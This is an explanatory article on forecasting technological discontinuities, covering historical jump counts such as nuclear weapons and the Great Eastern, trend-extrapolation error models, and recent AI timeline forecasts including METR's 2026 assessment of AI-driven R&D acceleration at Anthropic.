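# Forecasting sudden technological breakthroughs and their effect on AI and human-augmentation timelines

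## What a technological discontinuity is and which forecasts it could upset

Technological forecasters try to estimate when a technology will reach a given level. They mostly extend past progress into the future, so a sudden breakthrough can make their dates badly wrong. Such a breakthrough is called a technological discontinuity if it is a single advance that moves a measured quantity far ahead of its earlier trend. Forecasters disagree about how much to allow for discontinuities, both in artificial intelligence (AI) and in the less developed technologies that might one day improve human abilities.

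In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI milestones, published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group moved its dates only slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them, since three separate methods now gave similar answers. Less than three months later, on November 5, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had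 given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027. Lifland had previously given even odds that it would arrive by about 2030.

Outsiders can't easily check the evidence for this revision because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible reading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that people should have made many of these updates months earlier. If he is right, part of the revision reflects information that forecasters could have known before.

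METR's finding also falls well short of what historians of technology call a discontinuity. According to the underlying figures, quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year, which puts the company about one year ahead of its old trend. The usual threshold for a discontinuity is ten years ahead of trend, so a forecast can go badly wrong without one.

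### The basic terms

- A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a technology reaches a stated level. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, for example, gave a 60% chance in August that an AI able to replace a company's programmers would exist by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035.
- A trend is the pattern in past measurements that a forecaster extends. The forum LessWrong gives Moore's law as the classic example: the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.
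- A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measured quantity at least ten years ahead of where its earlier trend would have put it. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive, by the count in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technology trends.
- A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. The airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 mph a year afterwards.
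- A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) contained a large robust discontinuity, meaning a jump of more than 100 years that clearly lies outside any plausible extension of the trend.
- A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The same trends averaged about 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one chance in a thousand.

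The last two figures describe the same histories, and it is easy to use the wrong one. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. At 0.001 a year that comes to about 2.5% over 25 years. Someone who took the 32% as the chance of a large jump in the next 25 years would be too high by a factor of more than ten, because many of the histories run for centuries. (Even the 32% is something like an upper bound, since AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.)

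The ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for AI. If a forecaster expects a milestone in two years, a jump of much less than ten years' progress, or a trend break like the one METR reported, is enough to make the forecast wrong.

### Jumps in the laboratory, in products and in society

People call both laboratory advances and practical improvements "breakthroughs," but one can happen without the other. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity, the ability to carry current without resistance. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was in a property measured in laboratory samples, and it did not make power lines cheaper that year.

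Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a usable product that raised the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day by the equivalent of 10 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts thinks the gin may also have brought a jump of 10 to 100 years in the cost of ginning relative to the value of the cotton, and tentatively doubts that this jump was larger.

A technological discontinuity is different from a sudden effect on society, which even an excellent product can fail to produce. Penicillin treats syphilis, but the decline in US syphilis deaths was never more than ten years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons brought an enormous jump in explosive energy per unit of weight, but did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. Anyone claiming a discontinuity therefore has to specify which quantity jumped.

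The acceleration at Anthropic has so far occurred mostly inside the company. The models behind it are unreleased, as The Indian Express noted, and the company's own staff use them.

### The AI forecasts and their definitions

The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", which it defines as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

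The group's August update includes a simple model that shows where such a date comes from. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 2 means coding goes twice as fast. The forecasters assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date around May 2028. The group also derived a faster doubling time, about 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may well overrate the help they get. Changing this one uncertain input shortens the wait to 15 months and moves the date to November 2027, a shift of half a year without any sudden jump in progress.

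In November Lifland and colleagues turned to two more demanding milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. All of the forecasters expect it in 2027. A top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. An AI that can do researchers' work can presumably program, and the forecasters published no separate argument that programmers would be replaced later than researchers, so the 2027 date also implies an earlier date for the automated coder. The forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

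A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) gave a much later date. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most of the panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and if so, when. It defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

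The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen. The median date of 2050 assumes that it does, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065; the superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' median date is later. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which is somewhere in the late 2050s, interpolating between the published points. The panel answered in April and May 2026, half a year before METR's report. Superforecasters had also underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

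Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, asks when the first general AI system will arrive. In late July 2026 the forecast was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. To count, a single system must pass several tests. These include a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human, and assembling a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay this date without affecting the other forecasts.

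So the distance between 2027 and 2050 overstates how far these people disagree about the speed of progress. A company could use a superhuman AI researcher internally for years before anyone sold a system that met the panel's standard for every desk job at the required price. Mowshowitz points out that people also use "timelines" to mean, among other things, the time until AI changes the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Some real disagreement remains. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

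### Technologies that might raise human abilities

Human augmentation means raising the abilities of healthy people above the normal range. A cochlear implant instead restores an ability, giving a deaf person some of the hearing that others already have. Progress in restoring abilities does not automatically carry over to augmentation. An implant that lets a paralyzed person type ten words a minute by thought would help that person greatly, but it would be useless to someone who types forty words a minute by hand. Forecasters therefore can't date augmentation just by extending a trend in medical results.

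A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Much of the medical work aims to restore movement or speech, so evidence of augmentation has to come from gains in healthy users.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making products with machines that place atoms or molecules precisely. It is distinct from the nanomaterials already on sale. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this sort, so forecasters have no record of such products to extrapolate from.

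Genetic selection means choosing among embryos using predictions from their DNA about traits such as disease risk or, more contentiously, intelligence. Even if a breakthrough were sudden, any effect on research or the economy would come only after the children grew up.

Whole brain emulation would be a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. LessWrong notes that Anders Sandberg has calculated timelines for it from the technologies it would require. This differs from extending a single trend.

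### Two ways to upset a forecast

A breakthrough can move the date of a forecast event. An advance in AI research methods would do this directly, much as faster progress at Anthropic moved Lifland's date. An advance elsewhere could do it indirectly, for example, if some form of augmentation made AI researchers much better at their jobs.

A breakthrough can also make a milestone matter less without changing its date. Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and keeps it for its own use. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counts only commercially available systems, so its date for AGI could stay the same for some time after the events people wanted warning of had begun. Working brain emulations might have a similar effect, since they could take over a good deal of mental work without anyone having built the AI that the forecast is about.

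The panel's own answers are some evidence of this gap. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 will reach the top two levels of a ten-level scale, the lower of which is on a par with agriculture. Their answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of the conditional distribution, times 0.8). The comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but many of these experts evidently think AI could transform society before it meets the definition of AGI. To fix a forecast that failed in this way, the forecaster would need to ask about a different milestone, not just move the AGI date.

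The first step in testing the dates against sudden breakthroughs is to measure and count past jumps in the historical record. The second is to extend the current trend and estimate how far the extension could miss. The next step is to examine the warning signs that might precede a jump, the judgments of experts and forecasting panels, and how older predictions turned out. It makes sense to consider AI itself, brain-computer interfaces, molecular nanotechnology, genetic selection and brain emulation only after this work, and then to decide how far each should move a forecast.

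## Measuring jumps and counting how often they happened

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. This allows comparisons between different technologies, such as bridges and explosives. The results depend partly on judgment, because someone has to choose which quantity to measure and decide what the earlier trend was.

### Converting a jump into years

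AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in 2019. The researchers started with a supposed breakthrough, such as the cotton gin. They looked for a quantity it should have improved and that they could find historical figures for, such as pounds of cotton ginned per worker per day. Then they went through the figures in order and compared each new record with the trend up to that point.

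Suppose the trend starts at *m*₀ in year *t*₀, the previous record is *m*₁ in year *t*₁, and the new record is *m*₂ in year *t*₂.

- On a linear trend, the yearly gain is *r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀). The jump in years is (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁).
- On an exponential trend, the growth rate is *g* = ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀). The jump in years is ln(*m*₂ / *m*₁) / *g* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

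For example, suppose a quantity rises from 500 to 600 units in 50 years, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. The linear trend is 2 units a year, so the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at that rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. If the trend is exponential instead, the jump is 74 years.

Because the measure subtracts the time that has passed, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once has a jump of zero. The researchers estimated the past rate of progress roughly, by taking the average rate between the first and last points of a period they had chosen, without fitting a line to the points in between. They assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly followed some other shape. After one surprising leap they kept using the old rate, and they switched to a faster trend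 only after two leaps in a row. The second of two quick leaps can therefore look as surprising as the first.

When a trend is slow, a small improvement can count as many years of progress. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest existing freestanding structure by about two meters. The record had risen so slowly over the previous eleven thousand years that those two meters count as more than a century of progress. To separate such cases from the impressive ones, AI Impacts calls a jump robust only if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, so the label reflects one person's reading of a graph rather than a statistical test.

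### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a report by one of the project's main researchers, states that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so on an exponential trend each doubling took 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11.1 doublings, so the bomb came about 5,600 years early. On a linear trend, explosives had gained 0.0015 units a year, so the remaining 4,498 units would have taken about three million years.

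The 7,000-year figure in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also comes from an exponential trend, but it differs because of the endpoints. The calculation starts with gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and ends with hexanitrobenzene at 1.85 in 1942, so each doubling takes about 605 years. Rounding 1.85 up to 2 and 1,142 years down to 1,000 removes more than 1,200 years from the answer. The exact figure therefore means little, but the conclusion is safe because the bomb was more than 3,000 years ahead on every curve that AI Impacts tried.

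Explosives improved much faster after the first nuclear weapons in 1945. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) estimates that the best weapon of 1960 was 5 million times as effective as TNT. Effectiveness had doubled about ten times in 15 years, whereas a single doubling had previously taken centuries.

The size of a jump depends far more on the metric than on the curve fitted to earlier progress. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if development costs are spread over the first nine bombs. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. The comparison favors conventional explosives because their prices exclude the casing and everything else besides the explosive. Even so, these prices don't suggest a jump equal to thousands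 of years of earlier progress in explosive power per dollar.

### The Great Eastern and the telegraph

In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which had roughly six times the volume of the next largest ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with Royal Navy ships of the line, the biggest warships of the day, because the researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the warships' exponential trend in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (the ship's weight).

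But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially. Their tonnage fits a hyperbola:

tonnage = (1 / (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants, and *c* × year + *d* shrinks steadily until it reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. A ship launched in 1858 can therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of such a curve, whatever its size. On hyperbolic trends the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size.

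The hyperbola fits more than two centuries of naval tonnage without a single ten-year jump, whereas the usual curves produce eleven. But a curve can fit past data this well and still forecast the next decade badly, as this one did. The *Great Eastern* lost money for most of its life, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, measured the same ship by length in *Discontinuous Progress*. At 211 meters, the *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and he puts the jump at about 40 years, roughly a tenth of AI Impacts' 416. The two figures seem to measure different things. Other ships took 41 years to exceed the *Great Eastern* in length, so Sempere's figure looks like the time competitors actually needed to catch up, while AI Impacts' figure is the time they would have needed at the old rate of progress. Sempere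 also used different ships for comparison. Measuring length instead of volume does not explain the difference. If ships keep their proportions, volume grows as the cube of length, so on an exponential trend the logarithm of the jump and the yearly growth rate are both three times as large for volume, and the number of years is the same.

The size of the jump from the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump for a short message (140 characters, in Grace's account) at 2,085 years. The fastest ships took about nine days to carry a message between New York and London, while the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. At that rate, 700 words would have taken nearly five days, about half as long as by ship. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived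 sooner by sea. The cable failed after six weeks, and the next working one came eight years later.

### The results of the 2020 count

The introduction to Grace's report mentions 37 trends, but its statistics cover 38. The group found ten events that caused a large robust discontinuity in these trends.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
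| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
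| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The ten events produced 14 jumps in 12 trends, because one event can appear in several closely related measures. The pyramid appears in three trends for the height of structures, which were identical at the time, and the *Great Eastern* appears in two for ship size. This overlap makes the headline figure of 32% somewhat arbitrary. If one groups the trends into AI Impacts' 21 subject areas, nine areas (43%) had a large robust jump.

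Loosening the definition changes the count much more. The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years. Only 14 of the 39 were also robust.

Most of the 88 jumps were in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are measures of something good about a usable product that don't capture its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen of the trends were of this kind, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they had only two jumps among them, neither large. The two trends in AI, image recognition and chess, had none. These groups are small, but the results suggest that forecasters should be careful about using jumps in product features to predict jumps in overall performance.

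Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should also expect faster progress afterward.

Besides the average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, the group expressed their frequency in two other ways. They made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend, and they contributed 14% of a trend's total progress. (Among trends with at least one, the figures are 0.002 a year, 4.9% and 38%.)

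### Who chose the trends

These figures all come from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with likely jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then favored cases that looked promising and had usable data. Technologies that progressed steadily therefore had little chance of being included. About fifty of the suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished.

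Other errors lower the count, because the researchers followed certain trends for only part of their history and rarely judged a jump robust if the earlier data were sparse. The real price of books fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, for example, but they were too unsure of the figures to conclude much. The work led Grace to think that large jumps are more common than she had supposed, though still not that common. She expects many small mistakes in the data, but would be surprised if corrections changed the robust list by more than three events.

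Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by letting other people choose the technologies. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities, and judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia article. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the 50 (24%) "big." Guessing that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated a rate of four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

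He also estimated how long a technology goes before its first big jump. Counting from the first mention of each technology gives an average of 1,055 years, or about 0.001 jumps a year. But printing and aviation have histories that go back millennia. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or about a 1% chance of a jump each year. This figure covers only technologies that had a big jump at some point. Multiplying it by the 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump brings the rate back to about 0.1% a year.

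The agreement with AI Impacts is less impressive than it seems, because it depends heavily on the guess of one third. A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that Sempere's survey resembles the first stage of the group's own process, in which researchers search for promising candidates. Of the eight cases in both samples, Sempere had classed seven as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven, which suggests that a third may be too low. On the other hand, Sempere's entries range from the broad, such as robotics, to the narrow, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include at least one jump, which would make his rate too high for a single technology.

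Sempere answered that three jumps in eight cases can't settle much. If the true rate were 32%, eight cases would include two jumps 28% of the time and three jumps 27% of the time. He also sorted his list into broad and narrow fields, and 24% of each group had a big jump. But medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad fields, at 29% compared with 10% in the narrow ones.

Another critic rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival digging and hindsight, a researcher can find some graph on which almost any development looks continuous. He thought it would be more useful to know whether the effects looked sudden to the people who had to respond, as European ships must have to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed jumps away like this. He counted radar as a discontinuity even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War, partly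 because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. He added that if he had smoothed over some jumps, 12 in 50 would be a lower bound.

Sempere's own judgment is a larger problem for the count. He admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Wikipedia's editors may also have favored technologies with jumps, even without looking for them, because they were listing technologies that mattered.

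### Records arrive in clusters

Yian Yin and Dashun Wang (2026) use far more data in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, which covers more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. About 85% of the solutions come from the data-science site Kaggle. The nine datasets include superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests, Formula 1 racing and laboratory experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel. Yin and Wang call an attempt a record if it beats the best result so far on the same task, by any margin.

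The same three patterns appeared in all nine datasets. Most waits between records were short, but a few were so long that they took up most of the attempts. Records became rarer as attempts accumulated, though much more slowly than they would if each attempt were a random draw from a fixed pool. Records also clustered, so a task with a recent record was more likely to have another soon.

Yin and Wang explain this with a simple model. A solution consists of many components, each with its own score. With a fixed probability, an innovator makes a radical attempt and draws a new random score for every component. Otherwise the innovator takes the best existing solution and tries to improve one component. Each success moves the innovator on to a new component with room for improvement, which produces the clusters.

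In the model, the number of records after *n* attempts grows in proportion to *n* / ln *n*, so the chance that the next attempt sets a record roughly halves between the thousandth attempt and the millionth. If attempts were random draws from a fixed pool, that chance would fall a thousandfold.

The model also gives the chance of a long wait. If the last record came *Q* attempts ago, the probability of waiting at least *w* more attempts is approximately

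1 / (1 + *w* / *n*) × 1 / (1 + *w* / *Q*)

When *Q* is small compared with *n*, setting *w* equal to *Q* gives a probability of about one half. So a task that has gone 50 attempts without a record has a roughly even chance of going at least 50 more without one, and a task that has gone 500 has about the same chance of going at least another 500.

None of this measures how often large jumps happen. A 0.01% improvement counts as a record just as a fivefold one does, and the waits are counted in attempts, which may take minutes on Kaggle and years in a materials laboratory. The patterns also can't show how often radical innovation happens, because the model's main predictions are the same for any mix of radical and incremental attempts, as long as some are incremental.

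The data cast doubt on the common assumption that each year or attempt has the same independent chance of a breakthrough. AI Impacts' jumps also seem to cluster, since 14 of the 20 trends with a jump of at least ten years had more than one. If large jumps cluster as records do, a constant hazard rate overestimates the chance of a jump in a field that has gone a long time without one and underestimates it in a field that has just had one.

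### From counts to a probability

The same histories give both a yearly rate and a rate per new record. If we assume for simplicity that jumps are independent, the yearly rate of 0.001 implies a 2% chance of at least one large robust jump in 20 years. At 1.4% per new record, the chance of at least one in the next 20 records is 1 − 0.986^20, or 25%.

The two methods agree if a field sets a record about once every 14 years (0.014 divided by 0.001), which is a plausible pace for bridges or towers. If a field sets one record a year, the forecaster has to choose between a 2% chance of a hundred-year jump over 20 years, from the first method, and a 25% chance, from the second. With 50 records a year, the second method gives a 51% chance of such a jump within a year.

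In Yin and Wang's data from one series of programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution as when they could not. That doesn't mean publishing the leading entry makes a hundred-year jump 2.3 times as likely, because when people divide progress into smaller steps, they set more records but each is less likely to be a big one.

Another problem is that the yearly rate averages over long periods in which very little happened. Nine of the ten events, all but the pyramid, took place between 1858 and 1987, and they account for 11 jumps in the 38 trends. If the researchers had followed every trend from 1800 to 2020, that would be 0.0013 jumps per trend per year. They followed many trends for a shorter time, so the modern rate in this sample must be higher. If it were twice as high, the chance of a jump in a given trend would be about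 5% in 20 years. AI Impacts also pooled all the years of all the trends, including thousands of years with poor data, and got about 0.0002 jumps per trend per year, or 0.4% in 20 years. The choice of average therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than ten, before any correction for the choice of trends.

The 14% figure may be more useful for a milestone at a fixed level. If 14% of a typical trend's progress came in large robust jumps, a level chosen at random had about a 14% chance of falling inside one. Using this figure doesn't require guessing how many records or years lie ahead. However, it can't be used to estimate when the jump would come, and it has the same upward bias as the other two figures.

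AI Impacts defines the size of a jump in years. When explosives took 500 years to double in effectiveness, a hundred-year jump was an improvement of only 15%. For a quantity that doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold improvement, and a hundred-year jump is a factor of about 10^30. A forecaster therefore can't apply the rate of jumps in slow trends unchanged to a fast one.

Several of the ten events look modest when expressed as multiples. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, the pyramid was nearly five times as tall as the previous record, and the 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. A fivefold jump in a quantity that doubles every year would put it 2.3 years ahead of trend, well short of the ten-year threshold.

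## Extending a trend and estimating how far it can miss

Technologies drift away from their trends even when nobody makes a breakthrough. A forecaster who wants to allow for sudden jumps needs to know how large this ordinary drift is, because only a jump that is large by comparison will change a forecast much.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described transistors, but forecasters also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then *y* changes by the same amount, *μ*, every year:

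*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *μt*

Wright's law uses experience instead of time. It goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, and it holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *ωx*ₜ

Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. If production doubles that total every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast. If factories stop producing, the cost keeps falling under Moore's law but stays the same under Wright's law.

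Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws of this general kind on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and checking the forecast against what happened. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found little difference between the two laws across 51 products. They showed that Wright's law can do much better only if production grows unevenly. Their hindcasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

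Wright's law is more useful to someone deciding whether to subsidize a technology, provided that production causes the fall in cost. The fall in cost may also cause some of the production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Neither law helps with a technology that nobody makes yet.

Extrapolation has had some clear successes. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, reports that researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and that every count from the next four years fell within their prediction intervals. The review also describes a comparison of expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall, so agreement between several methods is weak evidence that they are right.

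### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Fitting a straight line to the data instead means assuming that the cost soon returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each shock has a permanent effect, so the forecast starts from the latest value.

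To forecast *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes, the forecaster averages those changes, multiplies by *τ* and adds the result to the latest value. The forecast can miss because of new shocks, which contribute a variance of *τK*². It can also miss because the estimated drift is wrong. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the drift by *τ* multiplies this variance by *τ*². The total is

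*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With ten years of past changes, this gives:

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the uncertain drift | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10*K*² | 10*K*² | 20*K*² | 4.5*K* |
| 20 | 20*K*² | 40*K*² | 60*K*² | 7.7*K* |

Doubling the horizon triples the variance, and at 20 years most of it comes from not knowing the true drift.

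In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of solar panels had a drift of −0.10 a year and a *K* of 0.15. Suppose a forecaster had found the same values in only ten yearly changes. The central forecast would be that the price falls to 37% of its current level in ten years, with a 95% range of 8% to 168%. For 20 years ahead, the central forecast would be 14%, with a range of 1% to 187%, so a decade of falling prices would not rule out a near doubling over the next two decades. These ranges allow for *K* being an estimate. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, and they estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

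These misses can also be measured in years of progress, as AI Impacts does with jumps. The standard deviation of the 20-year solar forecast is 1.16, which at 0.10 a year is 11.6 years of progress. Ordinary variation could therefore put solar panels more than ten years ahead of the forecast without any single advance large enough to count as a discontinuity. A true ten-year jump would be hard to distinguish from noise by the size of the forecast error alone. Solar panels had a volatile history, though. Across all the technologies in the study, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, so for a technology that improves quickly, the standard deviation of a 20-year forecast is about six years of progress.

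To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, using five past changes each time and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size, probably because shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. Once they allowed for this, the distribution of errors fitted well. The same correction would raise the standard deviations in the table to about 5.9*K* and 10.4*K*.

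They also found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning that huge misses were not much more common than the model implied. This is some evidence against frequent large jumps in cost, and it fits with AI Impacts' finding that most jumps were in product features rather than overall performance. But most of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. The researchers had also dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies because their improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will keep improving, so the errors in real forecasts are probably larger.

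### Which part of the record to use

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has fitted exponential trends to it from several start dates. With data from 2019 onward, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

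These rates soon lead to very different forecasts. A tenfold increase takes 23 months at the slowest rate, 14 at the middle one and 10 at the fastest. A thousandfold increase takes almost six years, 3.6 years and 2.4 years respectively.

According to the error formula, uncertainty about the drift accounts for two-thirds of the variance in a four-year forecast based on two years of data. That is a reason to use the longest record available, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts did improve as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16. But if the rate of progress has changed, the older data will bias the estimate toward the old rate.

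The models released since January provide a small test of these rates. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. Extending this by four and a half months gives about 8 hours at the slowest rate, 11 at the middle one and 15 at the fastest. By April 2026 the horizon had reached roughly 17 hours, according to a visual explainer by Globaia, which adds that METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. The fastest rate, which came from the shortest record, therefore gave the best forecast, but one uncertain measurement doesn't show which rate will hold for the next five years.

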